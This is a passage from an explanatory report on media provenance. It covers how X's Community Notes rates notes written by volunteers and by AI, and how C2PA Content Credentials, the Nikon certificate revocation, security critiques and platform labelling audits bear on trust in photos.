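If the threshold is 0.4, only the third note appears. The first has just as many favorable ratings, but the program attributes nearly all of them to the raters' politics. The fourth has support from both sides, but too few ratings to overcome the penalty.

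This method makes it much harder for one political camp to push a note through, however many members it has. But a false note can still pass if both sides believe it, and an accurate note that one side dislikes may stay hidden. An attacker could also build some accounts with left-leaning rating histories and others with right-leaning ones, then use both to support a note. X requires a verified phone number, which makes this more expensive but not impossible. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) cites research showing that biased raters can manipulate the system.

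### Accurate notes that arrive late

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites a study of Community Notes on Covid-19 and vaccines in which 97% of the notes examined were entirely accurate. Those topics have plenty of authoritative sources, so the figure may be lower for breaking news or a disputed video. The paper also cites a 46% drop in reposts after a note appears.

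Most Community Notes never appear on X. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 8.9% of the human-written notes and 18.0% of the AI-written ones. Most of the others didn't get enough ratings for a verdict. Some had plenty of ratings, but X's software held them back because the support came mainly from one side.

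Notes also tend to arrive after a post has spread. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health. The median wait was 10.4 hours for the first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict, and 87.9% of the notes never got a verdict. Suppose a false post would have received 1,000 reposts, 800 of them before its note appeared. If the note cuts the remaining 200 by 46%, it prevents 92 reposts, or about 9% of the total.

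*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that many of the volunteers' notes rely on the work of professional fact-checkers. If newsrooms and fact-checking organizations lose their funding, the volunteers will have less to cite.

### AI writers, human raters

Since September 2025, people have been able to connect AI programs that write notes. Human volunteers rate these notes like any others. Late that year, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of visible notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to the news site Indicator.

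R Street's comparison, in which AI notes did about twice as well as human ones, isn't quite fair because AI writers can only work on posts that enough users have already flagged, and such posts probably attract more raters. Li and Bakker avoided this problem by comparing their own AI writer's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, from November 2025 to January 2026. X showed 18.02% of the human notes and 13.07% of the AI notes. Human notes on these posts did about twice as well as human notes in general, which suggests that much of the AI advantage in R Street's data comes from the choice of posts.

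Li and Bakker's own comparison was unfair to the AI because its notes usually came later and had fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. They recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about ten points higher than human notes on a 100-point scale, but right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. The AI also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where written sources are often less useful.

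R Street also calculated that, among notes that got a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human notes. It argues from this that sending more raters to the best writers could nearly double the number of visible notes. That assumes the unrated notes are as good as the rated ones. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people choose what to rate and the calculation leaves out notes that X's software held back as one-sided.

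AI can shorten the wait for a first note, but people still have to rate that note. R Street found that the median wait for a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which AI drafts and people help to improve. The number of people writing at least one note a month was between 30,000 and 40,000 throughout 2024, according to Indicator, and fell in 2025, although participation grew in Japan.

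In 2024, before AI arrived, the top 1% of authors already wrote almost a third of the helpful notes, but eight contributors writing half of them is a much greater concentration. If several of these contributors' programs use similar models, the programs may make the same mistakes or miss the same topics. Human raters can reject bad notes, but rating can't fill gaps in coverage.

### Public data, private control

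Outsiders know this because X publishes the notes, ratings and scoring code. R Street worked from 35.5 million ratings, and Li and Bakker ran the scoring method themselves on a subset of the data. This kind of checking doesn't need a blockchain. Anyone could still anchor the daily files with OpenTimestamps. That would reveal whether X had later changed an old rating, but not whether it had left ratings out before publishing.

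X still decides how much agreement a note needs, which posts AI writers can work on and whether the program continues. R Street notes that X hasn't published its criteria for admitting AI writers or said who runs them. Researchers can document a bad decision but can't reverse it. Steemit's users had formal voting rights and could copy the whole blockchain. They couldn't keep Sun from winning control of the original, but being able to copy it gave them a way out when he took over.

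X can also withdraw the public data. Meta and TikTok have copied Community Notes without offering the same access to data, according to Indicator, so outsiders can't run the same checks on those platforms.

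## How Content Credentials work and where their guarantees end

Content Credentials start when a camera or program makes a file and signs its manifest, the record of where the file came from. This is earlier than Community Notes, which starts once a post has begun to spread. Readers decide for themselves whether to trust the signer, and nobody votes on the manifest.

### From the camera to the website

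Suppose the photographer in Porto has a camera that supports Content Credentials. When she presses the shutter, the camera writes several assertions, which are statements about the file. They might record that the camera created the picture at 9:12 on 3 March, and where. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard assertions and lets companies add their own, but a manifest needs only two. One lists what happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited". The other is the hard binding, a hash that ties the statements to this file. Because the manifest sits inside the file, the hash has to skip the manifest's bytes.

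The camera then hashes each assertion, puts the hashes into a structure called the claim, and signs the claim with its private key. If someone changes the time from 9:12 to 7:12, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they change the claim too, the signature check fails.

The manifest also includes a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the camera's public key. A larger authority may have vouched for the first one. A checking program follows this chain until it reaches an authority on the trust list. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a bank's website belongs to the bank.

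Certificates expire, so a manifest needs a trusted timestamp to show later that the camera signed the photo while its certificate was still valid. A camera in a flooded street may have no internet connection, but the agency's software can add the timestamp afterward, provided the certificate hasn't expired by then.

At the agency, an editor crops and brightens the photo, and the publishing system shrinks it for the website. Each program checks the manifest it receives, includes it in the new file as an "ingredient", and signs its own manifest.

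| Signer | New statements | The hash covers | Ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Created at 9:12 on 3 March in Porto | The original photo | None |
| Editing program | Cropped, brightened | The edited photo | The original photo |
| Agency's publishing system | Resized, published | The small web version | The edited photo |

An ingredient can also be one clip in a longer video, or the prompt that someone typed into an image generator.

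A reader of the website can inspect all three manifests but can't hash the camera's original, because the published file contains only the small version. She has to rely on the editing program's record that the camera's manifest matched the photo when the editor opened it. C2PA also allows gaps in the history. If the editor had cropped the photo in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials, the next signer would implicitly have vouched for the crop. The last signer therefore matters most. A reader who trusts the agency can accept a gap, but a dishonest agency can leave out an edit and still produce a valid signature.

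Even the last signer takes responsibility only for the assertions that the claim lists as "created", not for the "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere. A reader who misses the difference might think the signer had confirmed something it had only passed on.

### What a checking program reports

A full check of the photo has five steps:

1. Read the manifest and make sure its structure follows the standard.
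2. Check the signature on the claim, and compare the assertions with their hashes.
3. Hash the file and compare the result with the hard binding.
4. Follow the certificate to an authority on the trust list, and make sure that it was valid at the time of signing.
5. Ask whether the authority has revoked the certificate, for example because someone stole the key.

The standard makes the fifth step optional, which has caused some of the trouble described below.

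An open-source software library for Content Credentials sorts validation results into three levels. According to Docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*, a manifest is "Valid" if it is well formed and passes the cryptographic checks, and "Trusted" if its certificate also leads back to an approved authority. Any manifest that falls short of "Valid" is "Invalid". The table applies these levels to copies of the Porto photo.

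| The reader's copy | Result |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, from a signer whose authority is on the trust list | Trusted |
| Unchanged, from a signer with a homemade certificate | Valid |
| Someone painted out a person after the last signature | Invalid |
| The manifest is missing | Nothing to check |
| Unchanged, but the photographer staged the scene | Trusted |

A "valid" result doesn't prove that the signer is who they claim to be, because a fraudster can invent a news agency, make a certificate for it and get this result in an afternoon. A "trusted" result rules out homemade certificates, but the photo may still show a staged scene. A missing manifest doesn't show whether a photo is genuine, and the C2PA explainer's answer to whether readers should distrust such media begins with "Maybe".

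Readers can also use a trust list other than C2PA's, which is a list of approved authorities that certify cameras and software. IPTC keeps one for news publishers, and a user could keep a personal one. To check whether a particular newspaper published a photo, a reader would need IPTC's list or a personal one, or would have to recognize the newspaper's certificate.

### Finding a manifest that has gone missing

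Social media platforms often remove manifests, so C2PA offers two ways to find them again, called soft bindings. Both work only if someone has stored a copy of the manifest in an online repository.

One way to recover a manifest is with an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that carries an identification number. The watermark usually remains readable after compression. A checking program extracts the number and uses it to retrieve the manifest from the repository. The other way is with a fingerprint, C2PA's name for a perceptual hash, which doesn't require changing the picture. Fingerprints can produce false matches, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result.

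C2PA doesn't run a central repository of manifests. Each operator has its own privacy and storage policies, and a checking program has to know which operator's repository to query. It can find the address on a public list of watermarking and fingerprinting methods. C2PA members have also built prototypes of a decentralized lookup service. A shared ledger might be useful here, because it could direct a program to the right repository without one company controlling the directory. But if the company that stores the manifest closes, as many start-ups in this field have, a program can no longer use the watermark to retrieve the manifest.

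### Certificates instead of a blockchain

C2PA's environmental reason for avoiding blockchains applies mainly to proof of work and is much weaker for proof of stake. A better reason is that C2PA prefers technology software makers already know. Since 2000, PDF signatures have used the same type of certificate as Content Credentials, so a company adding Content Credentials to a product can reuse tested tools. A camera can also sign a photo offline, while anchoring it to a blockchain requires a connection.

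A blockchain would also have left C2PA with most of the same work, since some organization would still have to check the camera makers and publish their keys.

C2PA gave up a shared public record where readers might notice if a certificate authority issued a certificate to an impostor.

### Who may sign

Before 2025, C2PA kept its trust list internally and unofficially. It soft-launched a conformance program in June 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The program covers products that create manifests, products that check them, and certificate authorities. Applicants sign a legal agreement with C2PA and submit evidence that they meet its requirements. Only approved products can get a certificate from an authority on the list. The authorities set their own fees, so a trusted signature may cost money even though the standard is free to use.

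Applicants describe on a form how their product creates and stores its keys and how it guards against abuse, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. The certificate then records the product's security level, which could let a checking program distinguish a camera with a protected chip from software on an ordinary laptop.

In the first phase, applicants assessed their own products. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) explains that C2PA wanted to launch quickly and that proper audits would have been complicated. Self-assessment is a reasonable way to start, but the approval behind a "Trusted" result may therefore rest partly on a company's description of its own product.

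The program is also much narrower than Civil's registry, whose voters judged whether a newsroom was ethical. C2PA checks whether a product follows the standard and protects its keys. A propaganda outlet that uses approved editing software can get the same "Trusted" result as the agency in Porto. C2PA thus avoids having to decide which publishers are honest and leaves that to the reader.

### What the camera cannot see

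A camera records light, so it will sign a photo of an AI-generated picture on a screen, as the Content Authenticity Initiative says in its FAQ. The camera might also correctly record when and where the photo was taken, which makes the photo more convincing.

Sony has tried to close this gap with its *Camera Authenticity Solution*, which it says can check that the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject and not a flat screen. As of December 2026, the service covers still images but not video. The check should make it harder to use the simplest trick, photographing a screen, but a staged scene also has depth and could pass.

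### Nikon withdraws its certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in a software update. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw that let the camera sign image data it had not captured. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, and Nikon Rumors published the suspension notice the next day in *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

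Horshack first got the camera to sign a photo of a screenshot taken with another camera. He then got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a passenger plane, and an online checker accepted it. A bug in the camera's software had let its key sign false information, even though nobody had broken the cryptography.

Nikon then emailed its registered users to say it would invalidate every certificate from the period between launch and suspension. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) dates it to the week before 22 September. Photographers who had used the camera honestly also lost their proof, because nobody could tell their signatures from Horshack's.

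Revoking a certificate has an effect only if verification programs check whether it has been revoked, and by default the available ones didn't. When Horshack forced them to check, his pictures failed verification, as they should. He asked the developers of one tool to turn the check on by default, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done "everything they possibly could".

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) reports that Adobe's Inspect tool showed the pug image's signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another approved program, showed it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The paper dates the revocation to November 2025 and the test to more than six months later, which is impossible because the paper is dated 23 April 2026. The interval fits if it is counted from Nikon's September email instead. On either date, an approved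 program was still accepting a revoked certificate months later.

Nikon's service was still disabled in late August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

### The security critique of April 2026

Golaszewski and colleagues examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard, several checking programs and the conformance program. They also used formal methods, in which researchers describe a protocol mathematically and check whether an attacker could defeat its goals. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the US National Security Agency.

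They find that the standard makes only two security claims, and they argue that any such system needs three more.

| Goal | Does C2PA claim it? | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity: a checker notices changes to the manifest | Yes | Checkers may accept withdrawn keys |
| Weak file integrity: a checker notices changes to the protected bytes | Yes | The same problem |
| Timestamp agreement: signer and checker agree on the time | No | Someone can replace a timestamp unnoticed |
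| Validator consistency: approved checkers agree with each other | No | Approved checkers sometimes contradict each other |
| Strong file integrity: a checker notices changes to any byte | No | Unprotected details, such as location, can change unnoticed |

The paper concludes that the standard achieves none of the five, mainly because an attacker with a compromised key can sign anything and may never be caught. That flaw is serious, but the wording could mislead, because none of the paper's four examples shows anyone altering the protected pixels of a signed photo without breaking the hash. The hard binding still works against forgers who don't have a stolen key, and most don't.

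Someone could replace a photo's timestamp with another. The camera's signature protects the photo, and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing the camera signed refers to the timestamp. An honest time-stamping authority signs only the current time, so a replacement would normally make the photo look newer than it is. That would help the stranger who posted the March flood as "Lisbon this morning". An anchor on a blockchain would help readers catch this, because nobody could remove the March entry, but they would need the original file and a reason to look for the entry.

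The location problem comes from an attempt to protect privacy. The hash has to skip the manifest, but the standard also lets a signer exclude other parts of the file, so that a photographer can later delete where she took a picture. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the location from the hash. The team inserted a false location into a signed photo, and an approved checking program displayed it without a warning.

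Some genuine files also fail validation. A picture from a pilot program by Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. According to the paper, such failures are partly due to expired certificates. This is a problem for election records, which American law requires to be kept for 22 months. C2PA's timestamps are supposed to prevent failures from expired certificates, but they are optional, so an archive has to make sure it adds them.

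The conformance program's approval didn't prevent these problems. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the program has no security requirements for software that checks credentials, relies largely on what companies report, and doesn't examine their source code. They want mandatory revocation checks, timestamps that nobody can swap, protection for the whole file and independent audits. Until then, they advise against relying on Content Credentials for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

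In September 2025, C2PA had answered earlier critics by arguing that this type of certificate has worked for more than 30 years, and that a standard can't ensure that every product follows it correctly, which is why the conformance program exists. This is a fair response to a bug in a camera, but not to the complaint about revocation, because the standard itself allows software to skip revocation checks. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns.

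The advice against any use in journalism seems too broad. A news agency can sensibly use Content Credentials to check photos from its own photographers, because it knows their cameras and can phone them. Relying on a green checkmark for a stranger's photo is much riskier.

### Microsoft's comparison

Microsoft co-founded C2PA, which makes criticisms from Microsoft's own researchers more telling. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) compares signed manifests with watermarks and fingerprints.

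| | Signed manifest | Invisible watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of match | Exact | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
| Resists forgery | Yes | No | Yes |
| Survives removal by platforms | No | Yes | Nothing to remove |
| Survives deliberate removal | No | No | Nothing to remove |
| High confidence on its own | Yes | No | No |

Rating fingerprints as resistant to forgery seems generous, because forgers can engineer a match. Young and colleagues themselves consider fingerprints useful mainly to investigators.

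They then asked what a checking program could conclude if a company used all three methods and linked them through databases. A manifest check had three possible results, and the watermark and fingerprint checks had five each. The team found 60 combinations that could occur after various attacks and errors. Only 20 of these justified high confidence, and all 20 came down to two situations:

- The file contains a valid manifest from a trusted signer, and the hash matches.
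- A watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

If a platform removes the manifest but leaves the picture data alone, the watermark can restore full confidence. If the platform also recompresses the picture, the hash no longer matches. The watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the program can't rule out that someone altered the picture. This is likely to be the usual case for photos on social media.

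In this study, high confidence means that the file is the one the signer signed and that the signer's statements are unchanged. The team concludes that the statements are also accurate only if the signer, Microsoft in its example, both made and signed the file on its own secure servers. An AI company that generates an image in a data center can meet this condition, but a conventional offline camera cannot. Content Credentials therefore give stronger assurance when an AI company labels its own image than when a photographer wants to prove that a flood was real.

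Content Credentials are vulnerable because the owner of an ordinary computer can alter almost any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. A security chip can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop another program from using it. Phones are easier to secure because they can report whether someone has tampered with their software. Young and colleagues want cameras to create and sign manifests inside a protected part of the hardware. Such protection matters most for people who photograph in dangerous places with no internet access.

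They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make a real photo look artificial or an artificial one look real. For example, someone could use an AI tool to change a small patch of sky in the Porto photo. The new manifest would correctly record the use of AI, but a program that displayed only "edited with AI" would make the flood look fake. Showing which part changed, along with a small copy of the original, would let readers see how little the edit mattered.

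In the opposite attack, a forger could sign an AI image with a stolen camera certificate. Verification software could stop this only if someone had reported the theft and the software had up-to-date information. The Nikon case had exposed this weakness a few months earlier.

If a file carries no signals, investigators can try AI detectors, which look for traces of generation in the picture itself. Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's own detectors might be right about 95% of the time when nobody is trying to fool them. Even a detector that accurate could mislead people. If ten of 1,000 photos are AI-generated, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both real and generated photos, it will flag nine or ten of the fakes and about 50 real photos. Young and colleagues worry more about the fakes that a good detector misses, because people will trust its results most.

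### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A file can carry a valid manifest and a watermark that contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 AI images and gave each a 256-bit watermark. They signed each image with two manifests. One identified the image as AI-generated, while the other described it only as edited in a photo program.

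All 500 images with the misleading manifest passed the cryptographic check, and all still had a readable watermark. The team tried one of the images in the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking tool, which did not check for the watermark. The tool reported an AI-generated image when the manifest was honest and a human edit when it was misleading.

The checking program did warn that it didn't recognize the issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. The images were therefore "Valid" but not "Trusted". The experiment shows that a checking program doesn't compare the two signals, but not that an approved product would sign such a manifest. Nemecek and colleagues argue that an approved product could do so in ordinary use, since the standard doesn't require editing programs to look for a watermark before signing.

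They also built a program that reads both signals and reports contradictions. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including ones they had compressed, cropped or degraded to imitate a screenshot. The program counted a watermark as present if at least 192 of its 256 bits matched. An unmarked picture would match about 128 bits by chance and almost never reach 192, so the perfect score isn't very surprising. The researchers also knew which watermark to look for, while a public tool would need to read many companies' watermarks.

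A contradiction also doesn't show which signal is false. Young and colleagues rate watermarks as open to forgery, so someone could add an AI watermark to a genuine photo to discredit it. A joint check would correctly flag the file, but a person would have to find out what was wrong with it.

### Keeping the signer safe

A photographer who films police violence may want to prove that the video is real without revealing who shot it. Her name doesn't have to appear, because the signing key belongs to the camera or program and C2PA's core standard leaves out personal identity. For people who want credit, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes an extension that lets a named person or organization sign selected statements separately from the device.

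A manifest can expose someone without naming them. The time and place it records may be enough for the police to work out who was standing there. If a camera uses the same certificate for every picture, someone can link an anonymous video to holiday photos the owner posted under her own name. The thumbnail of the original, which Young and colleagues want verification programs to show, could reveal a face the editor had cropped out.

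In C2PA's example, a human-rights organization receives such a video, removes the details about the person who filmed it, and signs the new version before publishing it. This keeps those details from the public, but she has to trust the organization, and the file she sent still contains them.

She could also leave Content Credentials off, but people may then doubt her. Kaye and Dixon point out in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that missing metadata can count against a file. Young and colleagues see the same danger for people who record atrocities without access to these tools, and cite work on the subject by the human-rights group WITNESS. As signed media become more common, it may be harder for people who don't sign theirs to be believed.

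Privacy is also why C2PA made revocation checks optional. Under the method the standard allows, the checking program asks the certificate authority about a particular certificate, so the authority can see that somebody is looking at a file from that signer, and possibly from which internet address. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that programs instead download the authority's whole list of revoked certificates, so the authority would learn only that someone had fetched the list. The standard currently forbids this, although it seems better both for privacy and for catching revoked certificates.

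One proposal for handling the location is to use additional signatures instead of an unprotected gap in the file. The camera could, for example, sign two versions of the record, one with the location and one without, so the photographer could choose which to share. Nobody could then insert a false location without invalidating a signature.

Hiding which camera signed a file is harder. Birthmark, the proposed ledger for camera records, does it by splitting the information between the manufacturer and the servers. Cameras could also use a new certificate for every photo. This would stop strangers from linking two photos to the same camera, but the authority that issued the certificates might still be able to. Another option is a group signature, which proves that a camera in an approved group signed the file without showing which one.

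Anonymity makes a case like Nikon's harder to handle. If one owner misuses a camera and nobody can tell which camera it was, the manufacturer may have to revoke the whole group and invalidate all its members' photos. Many group-signature schemes avoid this by giving a manager the power to identify the signer. The photographer then has to trust the manager never to use this power against her, even under government pressure.

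## What happens to Content Credentials on platforms and in front of viewers

Readers usually get a copy of the agency's signed file made by a newspaper's website or a social network, and most of these copies have lost the manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loss to screenshots, re-encoding and "most upload paths".

### From upload to download

Suppose the agency in Porto sends its signed flood photo to a newspaper, and a reader posts the newspaper's copy on a social network.

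The newspaper probably serves its pictures through a content delivery network (CDN), a company that keeps copies of a site's files on servers close to its readers. To make smaller versions for phones, the CDN's software decodes the picture, calculates new pixels and writes a new file. Older software drops the manifest because its developers never wrote code to copy it. Even if the software copied it, the manifest's hash would no longer match the new pixels. To keep the record valid, the newspaper or the CDN has to sign a new manifest for each size.

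The social network processes the image in much the same way. Its app may shrink the photo before sending it, and its servers then make several more versions.

File size is another reason to drop manifests. Goedecke writes in *C2PA only works if everything is signed* that a manifest takes up tens or hundreds of kilobytes. That is little compared with a camera's original file, but a small web photo may be only 100 kilobytes. A platform that received a billion photos a day and kept a 50-kilobyte manifest for each would need another 18 petabytes of storage a year. News sites were removing metadata long before Content Credentials existed. An interview published by Sourcefabric, a newsroom software maker, describes a push to strip websites down to as few bytes as possible.

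Privacy is a better reason to delete metadata. Photo metadata can include the picture's location, and deleting all of it is an easy way to stop users from accidentally publishing their home address. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human-rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker installs editing software that supports Content Credentials and asks for her name, email address and country. She later wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the metadata might identify her. If a platform deletes everything, it doesn't have to work out which parts of a manifest are safe to show.

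A platform can also read the manifest when the file arrives, record that the picture is AI-generated and then discard the manifest. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Even if such a platform shows a label, readers have to trust the platform because they can no longer check the signature.

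A photo downloaded from the social network has no manifest. A watermark might still lead to a stored copy of the manifest, but only if someone added the watermark and kept that copy online.

### Testing the platforms with AI images

Platforms had promised more than this. According to Adobe (2024), by September 2024 TikTok had said it would label AI content that came with Content Credentials, Meta had joined C2PA's steering committee, and Google was exploring how to tell YouTube viewers that a camera had captured a video.

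A year later, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) described how reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube labeled the video, and viewers had to open the description to find the words "Altered or synthetic content". The test used a single clip. TikTok and LinkedIn had promised labels for video, while Meta and Pinterest had promised them for images but not for video.

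Indicator's two audits were much larger. In the first, from October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labeled 169, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labeled only content made with its in-app tool. Pinterest did best, labeling 55%.

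For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved since October.

Much of the failure came from companies using different tags. OpenAI and Google both use a C2PA manifest to state that an image is AI-generated, but they follow different versions of the standard (IPTC, 2026). Meta states this with an IPTC tag in ordinary photo metadata. The table shows which tags three of the platforms recognized.

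| Platform | OpenAI's manifest | Google's manifest | Meta's IPTC tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instagram | Apparently not | Apparently not | Sometimes |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognized tags from two of the three companies, which would explain why both scored 67% if Indicator used similar numbers of files from each company. IPTC recommends that every AI company write both kinds of tag. That would take little work, and on these figures it would help more than another improvement to the cryptography. Some labels would still be missed, because Instagram sometimes failed to recognize even Meta's own tag.

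Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but according to Indicator, it doesn't seem to add Content Credentials to images from its own meta.ai website, and Instagram doesn't seem to read them.

These tests were also easy for the platforms because the testers left the tags in place. Someone who wants to deceive people can remove the tags by posting a screenshot instead. All three tests used AI content, so they don't show what happens when a photographer posts a signed picture of a real flood.

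### What IPTC found on news sites

News publishers have more reason than social networks to preserve credentials, because they or their suppliers produced the photos. In 2026 IPTC began a regular crawl of news sites, called Metawatch, to see how much metadata reaches the published page.

IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) describes a program that checks pictures on a list of major publishers' sites. For each site, the program finds up to 20 recent articles through the news feed or sitemap. It takes one lead picture from each article, ignoring smaller pictures further down the page, and looks for camera data, IPTC's own fields and C2PA manifests.

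IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a manifest in the run of 1 July 2026. Thirteen of the 15 passed validation. Of the other two, one had an expired certificate and one had been changed after signing, which IPTC says is typically caused by a content delivery network.

OpenAI's certificate was on six of the images, IPTC's on four, Adobe's on three and Canva's on two. None of the signers was a camera maker or a newsroom, although an Adobe manifest could contain a camera's manifest as an ingredient. Four of the images came from IPTC's own website. The other 11 manifests the crawl found were on news sites, and probably more than half of those were on AI-generated pictures.

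IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) found that the share had risen to 0.54% of 7,350 images, or about 40, in its 1 November run. That is more than double the July figure, but the numbers are so small that a few publishers could account for the increase.

The crawl can't show whether a publisher removed a manifest or never had one, but other metadata offers a clue. News agencies have long embedded captions and credits in their photos, yet in September 2026, 89.3% of the lead images had no embedded metadata. News photos therefore seem to lose nearly all their metadata before publication, and a manifest would probably be lost too.

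Metadata loss also isn't decreasing by itself. In a 2018 survey, the company IMATAG found no metadata in 80% of editorial images, though it sampled pages differently. The Washington Post, whose reporters found eight platforms removing credentials, had credits in 31% of its images in 2019. In 2026, IPTC found no metadata in any of the Post images it sampled.

A publisher can fix this. USA Today went from 0% in 2019 to between 74% and 95% in the four 2026 runs that IPTC compared. Across those runs, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, but 18 went from some to none.

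Another rough count comes from FotoForensics, a site where people upload pictures for analysis. Goedecke reports that it receives about a dozen images with Content Credentials a week, or some 600 of the 900,000 it processes each year (0.07%). Nearly all the images with credentials are AI-generated. Neal Krawetz, a co-author of the April 2026 security critique, runs the site. Its users mostly upload pictures they doubt, so the sample isn't typical, but the result is close to IPTC's.

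### Phones, cameras and Apple's separate system

More devices can sign photos than these figures suggest. Google (2025) built Content Credentials into the Pixel 10's camera and Google Photos. In mid-2026 Goedecke described the Pixel 10 as the only phone that signed photos by default. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reported in June 2025 that Samsung's Galaxy S25 added credentials only to pictures edited with AI, so owners could not use them to prove that a photo was unaltered.

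Leica's M11-P was the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, in October 2023. Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. Nikon added them to the Z6III in August 2025 but suspended its service the following month. By June 2025, PetaPixel had asked every camera manufacturer why progress was so slow and found that they were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it.

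Content Credentials came to video later than to still photos. Kodera (小寺, 2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, reports from a conference in Tokyo that Sony's PXW-Z300 became the first camcorder with Content Credentials in 2025. Adobe Premiere can handle signed video, but the specialized editing programs that many newsrooms use can't. Still photos are further along, and more of the ones broadcasters receive now have credentials. Kodera advises broadcasters to measure, among other things, how many credentials survive their own production process. IPTC's results suggest that newspapers should do the same.

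Apple's decision mattered most, given how many people take photos with an iPhone, and in September 2026 it chose its own system. Apple (2026) describes Reference Image, a mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max:

1. The photographer switches the mode on, and the camera sensor restarts in a state that prevents its software from changing any pixels.
2. The sensor signs the raw picture. The phone adds one timestamp from before the shot and another from after it, so the time of capture must lie between the two. It renews the earlier timestamp about every 15 minutes on average.
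3. If she later needs proof, the phone sends this "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check it, turn it into a viewable picture and sign the result.

In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) points out that every Reference Image has the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't use the signature to link a picture to a phone. Gregory heads WITNESS, worked on the privacy risks of C2PA's standard and received a briefing from Apple before the launch. He calls the design the most reliable yet for showing what a camera captured, but notes that Apple doesn't say whether it checks for photos of a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same question and objected that photographers' anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

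Apple argues that C2PA's approach attaches provenance too late, after software has processed the picture, and that it can expose the photographer. Both complaints have some merit. But Apple's Reference Image is optional and works on only two expensive phones, so it won't make signed photos common soon. It also gives platforms another format to support when several can't yet read two versions of C2PA's. Recompressing a Reference Image would presumably break Apple's signature, as it does C2PA's.

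In Apple's *Camera and Photo Technologies Group Lab* (2026), an engineer explains that iOS 27 records AI edits to pictures in ordinary IPTC and Exif metadata, which the Photos app displays. Apple is also adopting SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026).

TikTok, by contrast, joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, and C2PA (2026) announced that the platform had labeled over three billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total combines Content Credentials with watermarks and labels that users add themselves, so it doesn't show how much the credentials contributed. Four months earlier, TikTok had missed about two-thirds of Indicator's test files.

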